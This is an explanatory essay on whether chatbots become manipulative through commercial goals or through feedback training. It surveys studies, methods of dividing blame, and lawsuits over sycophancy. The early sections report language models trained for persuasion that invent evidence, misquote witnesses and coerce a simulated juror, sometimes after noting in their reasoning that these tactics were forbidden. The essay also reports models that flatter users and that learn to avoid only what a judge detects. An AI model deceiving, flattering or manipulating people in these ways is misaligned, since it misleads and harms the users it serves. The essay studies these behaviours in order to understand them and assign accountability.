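The researchers sorted 42 persuasion strategies into 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable ones. The acceptable ones include logical argument, citing experts and telling stories. Four of the unacceptable ones distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence or misquoting a real witness. The other seven are coercive, for example making threats, making someone dependent, or telling the juror what probability of guilt to believe. The juror model also served as the judge, checking each argument against the definition of every strategy. To find invented evidence, it looked for specific people, objects, documents, dates or numbers that were not in the list.

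Training made the prosecutors far more persuasive. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model faced a sceptical juror who started at a 10% probability of guilt, and it raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also misquoted evidence more often and pressed the juror more directly to adopt a belief. In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained model invented a handwritten confession and footage from a pub's surveillance camera, even though the case came from the Old Bailey records, which end in 1913.

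Acceptable strategies could also succeed. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 trials, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt. They found that logical argument and anchoring, which sets a first figure as a reference point, were associated with larger changes in belief. Fabrication, misquotation and coercion were too, and were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. The reward did not depend on whether the model won honestly, so training could strengthen whichever strategies were easiest for it to use.

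The juror was unusually easy to deceive because its instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. A real juror would not have believed the surveillance footage. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often people would believe invented evidence, but a reasonable model of situations in which they cannot check what they are told, like that of the users who could not see that their booking had failed. The prosecutor's instructions told it to be honest about what it presented.

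The prosecutor may not have recognised every invention as a lie. When the researchers asked trained models whether their claims were true, the models accepted more false ones than they had before training. They did worse still when asked during the trial. After further training, they identified invented claims almost perfectly but still used about as many unacceptable strategies. A company whose model passes a test for recognising falsehoods could therefore still know little about whether the model will stop telling them.

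### Guidance, clean examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues tried three remedies on the prosecutors. The first was guidance, a prompt that listed all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 unacceptable ones. At the start, this reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The second was to train the models beforehand on clean examples, trials that a judge had found free of forbidden strategies. Guidance combined with examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, reduced the number by 45% and 16%.

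Neither remedy lasted well. Once the models went back to training on the juror's belief alone, they quickly returned to forbidden strategies, sometimes after correctly writing in their reasoning that these were not allowed. The models with clean examples still behaved somewhat better than those without.

The third remedy subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy the judge found. Combined with guidance, this cut forbidden strategies by 57% and 55%. Adding the clean examples increased the cuts to 72% and 60%. But persuasiveness also increased less. With all three remedies, the change in the juror's belief grew by 31% and 48% during training, compared with roughly 76% and 132% when the reward was based on belief alone. A company under commercial pressure would notice this difference, and its managers would have to decide whether to accept it.

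Distortions proved harder to remove than coercion, and the formula may explain why. An invented confession that takes the juror from 45% to 90% adds 0.45 to the prosecutor's reward and brings a penalty of 0.3, so the prosecutor still gains by inventing it. The penalty also applies only once for each kind of strategy, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty.

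The figures depend heavily on one model, which served as the juror, imposed the penalties and later counted the strategies. Training against a judge can teach a model to avoid what the judge detects, as happened with the simulated booking chatbot. People who reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 trials agreed with 95% of them, but they saw those verdicts first, which tends to raise agreement. The combined remedy still worked when a DeepSeek model was the juror instead.

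A larger problem is that the list accepts time pressure, reminders of past kindness, and appeals to guilt or fear. These strategies may be fair in a courtroom, where a defence lawyer can answer them. But De Freitas and colleagues counted it as manipulation when a companion app made users feel guilty for saying goodbye. A companion trained with these penalties could keep doing this without being penalised.

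### From short persuasion to months of conversation

The simulated audiences in these experiments might have rewarded lies that real people would not. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the best check, and reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a real person's political opinion, then had chatbots generate at least twelve replies at every turn and send the one the reward model scored highest. For open models, this made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

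Persuasion and accuracy also conflict when chatbots talk to real people, but much less than in the mock trials. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a chatbot to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The most persuasive chatbots packed their replies with factual claims, and seem to have become less accurate in the process.

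Commercial rewards do not always teach a model to deceive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes customer service agents that sometimes had a private business reason to deny a customer a refund or another entitlement. The researchers first confirmed that each model knew what the customer was owed, to avoid mistaking ignorance for lying. Some of the 18 models lied under the incentive although nobody had told them to, while others rarely did. Training for honesty reduced the lying, but none of the business-aligned rewards increased it by more than chance would explain. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a commercial reward has taught the model in any particular product to deceive.

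These experiments were all far shorter than the conversations in which people have suffered the worst harm. El and Zou's audience read a single paragraph, the prosecutors had three turns, and Hackenburg's participants talked for about nine minutes. Some users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over a few months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Over months, a chatbot has far more chances to learn what works on one person, but the user also has more chances to notice the manipulation, and friends have time to intervene. It is therefore hard to say whether the short experiments overstate or understate the danger.

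### Four conditions that would separate the goal from the training

None of these studies varies a commercial goal and training on user feedback independently, and no published experiment seems to. So's experiment changed the goal but not the training. El and Zou, and Wei and colleagues, compared models before and after training, but every model already had the task of selling or persuading, as did Hackenburg's chatbots. The customer service study comes closest, because it tested differently trained models with and without a business incentive, but its rewards came from scoring the agents' conduct, not from users' ratings.

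The missing experiment needs four versions of one chatbot, all starting from the same saved model:

| | Training on shuffled ratings | Training on real ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to help users with what they came for | Neither cause | Feedback alone |
| Instruction to bring subscribers back | Goal alone | Both causes |

Shuffling gives each conversation a rating that belongs to another one. The two columns then have the same number of conversations, thumbs-ups and training steps, but only the real ratings show what pleased people. Without this control, researchers could mistake the effect of any extra training for the effect of feedback. The two instructions should be equally long and forceful, as So's profit and safety objectives were. The charity in the invented case corresponds to the version with feedback alone, and the subscription company to the version with both causes.

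Researchers would also have to separate the effects of the goal given during training from those of the goal given during testing. Training a model to write insecure computer code can make it malicious in general. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a model trained this way under a system message calling it a malicious, evil assistant later behaved well without that message, but became malicious again when told it was evil. A chatbot trained under an instruction to bring subscribers back might likewise manipulate people only while that instruction is present. So the researchers should test each of the four versions under both instructions. Any manipulation that persists without the commercial goal would be in the weights.

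The users should differ only in how vulnerable they are, as in the simpler test of training with and without ratings. The conversations should run for weeks, and the researchers should decide beforehand what counts as harm, for example discouraging a user from seeing friends. The judges should be people who don't know which version they are reading, helped if necessary by a model that played no part in the training.

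The number of conversations must be large enough to detect an interaction, which is harder than detecting a difference between two versions because chance errors from all four add up. If harm occurs in a share p of conversations and each version has n of them, then

standard error of the interaction ≈ √(4 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If p is about 10%, the researchers would need about 1,100 conversations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of five percentage points. They would also need to train each version several times, since one training run may turn out worse than another by chance.

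A line in a system message reproduces only part of a company goal's influence. In a real firm, the goal also affects which signal the engineers use and which candidate the managers release, as it probably did when OpenAI picked HH. In a second stage, researchers could train five candidates for each version, then release the one with the most return visits if the goal is commercial and the one that serves users best if it is not.

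The simulated form of this experiment would be cheap. All of El and Zou's reported experiments took about 75 hours of computing on single graphics processors, plus fees for the models that played the audience and the judge. Testing on real users would be slower, and ethically harder because one version might cause the harm being studied. The researchers would have to recruit consenting adults, exclude anyone in crisis and agree in advance when to stop.

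## Calculating how much each cause contributed

Suppose that researchers had run the experiment with four versions of one chatbot and counted the harmful replies in 10,000 conversations between each version and vulnerable users. These results are invented:

| | No feedback training | Feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| No strong engagement goal | 2 | 10 |
| Strong engagement goal | 6 | 40 |

The company sells the version with both causes, so its users get 40 harmful replies where a chatbot with neither cause would have given 2. Of the 38 extra replies, the goal produces 4 by itself and the training produces 8 by itself. The other 26 are the interaction:

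interaction = 40 − 6 − 10 + 2 = 26

This calculation assumes that if the causes did not interact, their effects would add up to 14 harmful replies (2 + 4 + 8). One could instead assume that the effects multiply. The goal alone triples the number of harmful replies and the training alone makes them five times as common, so together they would produce 30 (2 × 3 × 5), leaving only 10 to explain. Both calculations are legitimate, but addition suits questions of blame better because it counts harmful replies, each of which reached a person.

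### Removing one cause at a time

One way to measure a cause's contribution is to calculate how much harm would disappear without it. If the company dropped the goal and kept the training, harmful replies would fall from 40 to 10, a reduction of 75%. If it dropped the training and kept the goal, they would fall from 40 to 6, a reduction of 85%. These shares add up to 160%.

Epidemiologists call such a share an attributable fraction. Morton Levin introduced the measure in 1953 in a paper on lung cancer. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, writes it as

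attributable fraction = (P(D) − P(D | not E)) ÷ P(D)

P(D) is the probability of the disease in the whole population, and P(D | not E) is its probability among people not exposed to the suspected cause. In the chatbot example, D is a harmful reply and E is either the goal or the training.

A total above 100% is normal. Levine explains that a heart attack attributable to high blood pressure is often attributable to high cholesterol too, because removing either would have prevented it. Similarly, removing either the goal or the training would prevent the 26 replies in the interaction, so both fractions include them. The goal can therefore account for more than 15% of the harm even if training accounts for 85%.

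The four totals don't show what caused any particular reply. Either cause alone might have been enough to produce some of the replies. If that was true of four replies, then 30 needed both causes, not 26. The 75% and 85% stay the same, provided that neither cause ever prevents a harmful reply. So if one of the 40 injured users is chosen at random, there is a 75% chance that the reply that user received would not have occurred without the goal. Nobody could tell from the reply whether this user was among the 75%.

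### Dividing the interaction

Anyone who wants shares that add up to 100% has to divide the 26 replies between the causes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the best-known method in 1953 as a way to share the gains when several players cooperate. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) explains that the players join a group in random order, and each gets credit for whatever the group gains when they arrive. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders.

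With two causes there are only two orders. If the goal comes first, it adds 4 harmful replies and the training then adds 34. If the training comes first, it adds 8 and the goal then adds 30. The averages are

goal = (4 + 30) ÷ 2 = 17

training = (34 + 8) ÷ 2 = 21

Each cause gets the harm it does alone plus half of the interaction. The two amounts add up to the 38 extra replies, so the goal's share is about 45% and the training's is about 55%.

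Shapley showed that no other division satisfies a few simple postulates. The shares must add up to the whole, which Shapley calls efficiency. Players who contribute equally must get equal shares (symmetry). And if we divide two sums separately, each player's two shares must add up to what that player would get if we divided the combined sum (additivity).

The equal split of the interaction comes from symmetry. In one of Shapley's examples, some players own a left glove and others own a right one. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. With one player of each kind, each gets 50 cents. Few people would object, because nothing else distinguishes the two owners. But a company's goal and its training method differ in many ways that might matter to us, and the calculation ignores them. The experiment measured an interaction of 26 replies, but the assignment of 13 to each cause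 comes from the symmetry rule. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, accordingly presents the Shapley value as a normative answer to how people ought to divide something.

We could use a different rule, such as dividing the interaction in proportion to what each cause does alone, a ratio of 4 to 8. The goal would then get about 12.7 of the 38 replies, or a third, and the training would get the other two-thirds.

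The Shapley value also depends on how we list the causes. Suppose an investigator counts collecting ratings and training on them as separate causes, neither of which has any effect without the other. There are now three causes and six orders, and each cause gets 12.7. The goal's share drops from 45% to 33%, although the company and the chatbot haven't changed. A company could therefore play down its commercial motives by listing its engineering decisions in great detail.

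Under an equal split, the larger share goes to whichever cause does more harm alone. The difference between the two shares, 21 and 17, equals the difference between the harm each cause does alone, 10 and 6. The 40 harmful replies in the product on sale don't affect this difference. Rates as low as 6 and 10 per 10,000 are hard to measure. Researchers would need about 78,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of telling them apart.

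Epidemiologists use the same averaging for diseases with many causes. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) applied it to ten risk factors for stroke, including smoking, diet and high blood pressure. They recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000 orders, because ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

Levine, following the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, rejects calculating shares at all. In a 1978 paper on nature and nurture, Kempthorne argued that when several forces together produce an outcome, dividing the causation between them numerically is meaningless. This is right if the shares are meant to describe how the chatbot came to harm people. The 26 replies needed both causes, and no further experiment would reveal how much of each reply came from one of them. A division can still be useful as a rule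 for sharing a bill, as long as whoever uses it defends it as fair and does not present it as a measurement.

### When the goal is the reason for the training

The calculation so far treats the goal and the training as independent, as they would be in an experiment, but in a company they usually aren't. People at the company chose to train on ratings, possibly because they wanted more visits. If so, the goal would do some of its harm through the training, and giving the training 55% of the total would wrongly attribute more than half of the goal's influence to a technical decision.

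To deal with this, we can distinguish the goal's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect includes everything that would change if the company had a different goal, including its choice of training. The direct effect is what would change if the training stayed the same. If the company would never have trained on ratings without the goal, then

total effect of the goal = 40 − 2 = 38

direct effect, with the training in place = 40 − 10 = 30

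direct effect, without the training = 6 − 2 = 4

The rest of the total effect is indirect, because it passes through the choice of training. It is 8 replies if we use the direct effect of 30, and 34 if we use the direct effect of 4. The interaction of 26 counts as direct in one calculation and indirect in the other, so separating direct from indirect effects doesn't settle who should be held responsible for it either.

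Ferguson and colleagues had the same problem with strokes, since a better diet can also lower blood pressure. In their method, removing a risk factor also changes the factors that depend on it. In the chatbot example, removing the goal first also removes the training, which prevents all 38 extra replies and leaves none to attribute to the training. Removing the training first prevents 34, and removing the goal then prevents the other 4. Averaging over the two orders attributes 21 replies to the goal and 17 to the training, the reverse of the earlier result.

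Which result applies depends on what the company would have done without the goal:

| Without the goal, the company would have | Harmful replies | Total effect of the goal | Goal's average share | Training's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on ratings anyway | 10 | 30 | 17 | 21 |
| had an even chance of training on them | 6 | 34 | 19 | 19 |
| not trained on ratings | 2 | 38 | 21 | 17 |

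The invented charity belongs in the top row because it trained on ratings simply to save money. A company might also use ratings for other respectable reasons, such as learning what ordinary users want. But a company that turned to ratings only after its growth stalled would belong nearer the bottom. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have rewarded thumbs-up ratings when training its withdrawn GPT-4o update if it had not cared about daily use, so any division of the harm from that update is uncertain too.

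"Without the training" is just as vague. The company might have used paid raters or a survey six months later, or it might have stopped after the first stage of training. Each alternative would have produced a different number of harmful replies. Levine makes this point about obesity, drawing on the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. The number of deaths that ending obesity would prevent depends on whether people lose weight through diet and exercise, liposuction or a catastrophe. An investigator should describe in some detail what the company would have done instead before calculating anything.

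The training is still a cause, although the goal led to it. Even in the bottom row, a company that kept its goal but refused to train on ratings would have prevented 34 of the 40 harmful replies.

### Estimating the effect of a training stage

Retraining a large model to see what would have happened is expensive. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, offer a cheaper estimate. They divide a model's training into stages and ask how the final model would have behaved if the updates from one stage had never happened. For a stage S, the effect is

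effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here x is a test input, θ is the final model's weights, and γ is a score for the model's behaviour. In their experiments, γ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. For a chatbot, γ could be the probability of a harmful reply to a message from a vulnerable user.

The existing model supplies γ(x, θ). Zhang and colleagues estimate the other term from records of the training, without retraining the model. For each step of the stage, they take the change it made to the weights, calculate how later steps would have enlarged or shrunk that change, and multiply the result by the sensitivity of γ to the final weights. They then add up the estimates for all the steps.

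The researchers first tried the method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one test they removed all but one of the 4s from the training images, and the method correctly identified the step that had used the remaining 4. They then tried it on classifiers for hair colour in photographs, toxic online comments and chest X-rays. To check the estimates, they retrained the models with a stage left out and compared the results. The correlation averaged 0.95 for digits. For the other tasks it ranged from 0.55, for an early stage with photographs, to 0.98.

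These are good results, but a high correlation shows only that the method identifies which test inputs a stage affected most. Estimates that were always half the true size would have the same correlation, and dividing harm into shares requires the true size. None of the tests involved a person talking with a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method will work on very large models. The possible error also grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows the stage. It is therefore smaller for feedback training, which usually comes late, unless the company repeats that training every few weeks and many more rounds follow the one that did the damage.

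The method has a more basic problem with interactions. In principle, the effect of leaving out one stage includes its interactions with all the others, but the method estimates that effect with a first-order approximation, which treats every effect as linear and so adds up the effects of several steps or stages. Even if such a method measured both single effects in the invented example perfectly, it would predict that removing the goal prevents 30 harmful replies, removing the training prevents 34, and removing both prevents 64. The chatbot gave only 40 harmful replies, so the method would predict minus 24 after both were removed.

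Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, show that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of real retraining. They study groups of training examples, and add a second-order term for each pair in the group. In the chatbot example, the corresponding term is −26, and the estimate becomes

30 + 34 − 26 = 38

which is correct. In tests on fairly small classifiers, their estimates matched the results of retraining substantially better than plain sums did. A similar correction could be added to the method for stages, but it would only measure the interaction. Somebody would still have to decide how to divide it.

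A company goal also affects decisions outside training, such as which candidate to release, so it is not a training stage. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices by other people.

### Testing the model after each stage

A simpler method is to test a saved copy of the model from the end of each training stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues did this for sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three published tests on three families of open models. Before preference training, models that had learned from example replies already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may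 matter more than people's taste for flattery.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for one of the same models, OLMo 3, whose rate of giving in to users more than doubled during preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on 13 saved models. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to a claim in the question, but they rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, while every model with further training did. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because users also objected in one of Yang and colleagues' tests, and there the models that had only learned to predict text gave in more often than those with further training. For now, which training stage appears to be at fault depends on the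 test.

Saved copies also show the stages in only one order. If two stages interact, comparing the copies attributes the whole effect of the interaction to the later stage. In the invented example, a company that already had the goal and then added the training would see harmful replies rise from 6 to 40 and might blame the training for 34 of the 38 extra replies. If either of two stages would have taught the model the same habit, the earlier one gets all the blame.

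An investigator also cannot rely on reading the training data. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic when it was trained on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that this increase could not be traced to the content of the replies, and that removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced it only slightly. The increase was predicted by how sycophantic the model that wrote the chosen replies was compared with the model that wrote the rejected ones. OLMo 3 seems to have picked up this difference from pairs that looked neutral. The comparisons did not come from a chatbot's users, so the findings are limited evidence about thumbs-up ratings, but they show that a dataset can look clean and still teach a model to flatter.

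### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure something different, which is how close a cause came to being decisive. They define

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the result was 11 to 0, five other people would have had to vote differently first, and each voter's degree is 1/6.

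When a harmful reply needed both the goal and the training, each has a degree of 1. When either would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/2, because the other would have to be absent before it became decisive. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. Unlike shares, they show whether a company could have prevented the reply by changing either cause or would have had to change both.

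Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they know before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a manager approves feedback training, thinking there is a 5% chance that it will be decisive in harming somebody, the manager's degree of blame is 0.05. If a competent manager would have put the chance at 60%, we might prefer to use 0.6, since Chockler and Halpern allow for what a person should have known. Their definitions deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter morally.

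### Records an investigator would need

A company can usually observe only some of the four numbers in the invented example. It can find out how often the product on sale harms people. If it had the goal before it began to train on ratings, it may be able to get the figure for the goal alone from an old version. The other two versions probably never existed, so somebody would have to build them.

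| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Reward weights, training data and the source of each reply | Repeating the training without users' ratings, or with a different signal |
| Earlier model versions and training logs | Starting the reruns from the right point and estimating the effect of each stage |
| System messages and the rules for choosing a release | Recreating the company's decisions with and without the engagement goal |
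| A/B test results and transcripts for every candidate | Measuring harm to vulnerable users, and checking whether managers passed over a safer version |
| Launch memos and earlier proposals | Judging what the company would have done without the goal, and what its managers knew |

The training logs need to be unusually complete. Zhang and colleagues' method uses the model's weights and the state of the training software at every step, so an investigator would have to reconstruct any steps the company didn't save. Zhang and colleagues also warn that someone could disclose only the favourable results, so the investigator should choose which stages and versions to test.

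Even with complete logs, an investigator cannot determine from a rerun whether managers with a different goal would have ordered the training. The investigator has to rely on memos, rejected proposals and testimony from people who were there.

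## How courts, statutes and juries divide the fault

Juries regularly divide the fault for an injury without retraining any models. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury did so in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as Kaley, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and blamed them for her depression and her distress about her appearance. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta, which owns Instagram, 70% responsible and Google, which owns YouTube, 30% responsible, so Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. Both companies rejected the verdict, and Google said it would appeal.

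Lawyers call this comparative fault, which means dividing responsibility for an injury by percentage among the people and companies at fault. The jury gave no percentage to the algorithms that chose what Kaley saw next. The percentages also don't show how much of her depression came from the apps. On that question, the jurors only had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her struggles. Several causes can each be a substantial factor, just as both the goal and the training were necessary for most of the harmful replies in the invented experiment. The companies' lawyers pointed to abuse at home, which Kaley's medical records mention. The jurors could believe the abuse had harmed her too and still find against the companies.

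Her lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, partly because a federal law, Section 230, protects companies from liability for what their users post. Focusing on these features also made the fault easy to locate, because people at the companies had designed each one and could have removed it. Fault for a chatbot's flattery can be harder to locate, because no engineer has to write it and there may be no single feature to remove.

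A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect young users from predators. A claim that a company misled the public about safety avoids much of the difficulty about goals and training. The wrong lies in what the company told people, so it matters little how the product became unsafe.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

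Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A chatbot company therefore can't benefit from having a jury assign part of the fault to the model, a share that nobody would have to pay. The definition of AI includes systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so the rule applies whether somebody wrote the objective down or the model learned it in training.

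The legislature acted mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that became the section, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which this defence had succeeded. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

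Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The final text addresses this by stating that a defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

Suppose the lonely man from the invented case falls seriously ill after months of isolation and sues a company that neither intended nor foresaw what training produced. The company's lawyers cannot tell the jury that the model decided by itself to keep him at home. They can say that nobody wanted this to happen, but that does not defeat a negligence claim, because in California people are liable for a lack of ordinary care as well as for willful acts. A lack of intent helps the company mainly against punitive damages, which require proof of malice, oppression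 or fraud.

A better defence for the company is that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But courts usually ask whether a reasonable company would have expected this general kind of harm, not whether it would have predicted the exact reply. A company could have made the argument fairly convincingly in 2021. Since then, Anthropic has developed a sycophancy test, Williams and colleagues have published their experiment with the simulated pharmacist, and OpenAI has withdrawn an update because it flattered users. In December 2025 a group of attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General has published, lists hospitalisations for psychosis among the results and warns that people without earlier vulnerabilities have also suffered. Each such warning weakens the defence, so when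 a company released a model may matter as much as how it trained the model.

The company can also dispute causation by arguing that the man would have stayed at home anyway, or that the chatbot would have discouraged him even without the training on ratings. Rerunning the training without the ratings could test the second claim, but the company holds the records needed to do it.

Section 1714.46 has no rule about harm that happened before 2026. Many of the injuries in the current suits against OpenAI happened before then, so courts may have to decide whether the section covers them. It also leaves open who should get the blame that jurors feel belongs to the machine.

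### Where mock jurors put the machine's share

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans recruited online to divide the fault in invented accidents involving generative AI. Each participant read about two of four accidents. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and they could change their answers.

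About 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one of their two cases. They did so in nearly 40% of judgments about a leaked manuscript, where the deploying company had contributed to the harm, but in under 10% of judgments about a weight-loss plan, where it had not. People who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they used were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the scenarios.

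Three participants each first assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Once they could no longer blame the AI, each divided the blame differently. The last column shows how much of a $100,000 loss the victim could claim under ordinary comparative fault, which deducts the victim's own share.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Victim can claim |
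|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| The victim and the user take more | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The middle row follows a simple formula:

new share = old share × 100 ÷ (100 − the AI's share)

The participant in the bottom row held the company less responsible after learning that its machine could not be at fault.

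Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of that blame to the victim, the user or both. The victim's share rose in 40 of them. These counts overstate the problem if everyone's share should grow in proportion, as American courts commonly arrange when a party at fault cannot pay. Counting only increases beyond that proportion, blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), and to the victim in 13 of these.

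Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. They show how a court could assign the AI's whole share of the fault to the company by treating the AI like an employee, but they don't commit to the view that the company should take it. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for having to pay the victim's full damages.

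In some states a victim who is at least half at fault gets nothing, so a few percentage points can cost the victim the whole award. A few states deny compensation to victims who are at fault at all. States also differ on what happens when several defendants share the fault. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything from any one of them. The difference matters when a defendant is insolvent. Suppose a jury finds a bankrupt chatbot company 80% at fault for a $100,000 injury and its wealthy business partner 20%. The victim can collect $20,000 from the partner under proportionate liability, but the full $100,000 under joint and several liability.

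The researchers recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Participants in the experiment rarely invented a little fault for a rich company so that the victim would get paid, which critics might fear jurors would do under this rule. After learning about a rule with a threshold, participants crossed it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not heard of it. One participant who had learned about the rule cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow a payment, and gave the same reasons as before. Joint and several liability would not help when blame moves only from the machine to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

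In every scenario, the user and the victim are different people, and none involves a chatbot that manipulates its own user. In one, criminals clone a voice to fake a kidnapping. In others, a man passes an AI's weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems, an editor gives an author's manuscript to an AI system that leaks it, and an AI system deletes files from a server with no backups. When a chatbot manipulates its user, the user is the victim, so any blame that moves from the machine to the user reduces the victim's compensation. The leakage could therefore harm victims more than in the experiment. But jurors might blame a deceived user less than a criminal or a careless editor. The participants also decided without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors, and no scenario included a company that profited from the harmful behaviour.

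### What the states allege

Most of the states suing OpenAI allege that the company wanted its model to flatter users, so a jury may never hear much about how training teaches a model to flatter. OpenAI disputes the states' claims.

Florida sued first, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". It alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations on purpose, to gather training data for OpenAI and sell more expensive subscriptions. It is more cautious about teenagers, calling the design reckless at best and willful at worst. The complaint describes training, including the default setting that lets OpenAI train on users' conversations, but only as a way to make ChatGPT more lifelike and OpenAI more valuable. Its account of how sycophancy arose does not include the possibility that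 training produced flattery by accident.

Florida's evidence fits either explanation. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also recounts the case of Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. When it told him he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, he bought one. This evidence shows how the chatbot behaved and that OpenAI profited, but training on user feedback could have produced the same behavior without anyone planning it.

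Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleges both "manipulative design tactics" and "a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms ChatGPT's safeguards. That nearly describes the two gaps together, but Mayes accuses OpenAI of embedding the tendency, which again suggests intent. Idaho's attorney general describes ChatGPT as "designed to be overly agreeable", according to KIVI-TV's *OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT safety, Idaho lawsuit claims*. Iowa's petition puts more weight on what OpenAI failed to do, alleging a lack of proper warnings and restrictions, especially for minors, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026).

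The other filings mix the two kinds of accusation. In the excerpts in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, Nebraska alleges "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct", West Virginia refers to a "uniquely dangerous design", and Montana argues that AI companies must guard against foreseeable harm. Oregon followed on 17 November with a suit for at least $2 billion. It alleges that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" ChatGPT to hook users, partly through sycophantic replies, but also sues for negligence, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026).

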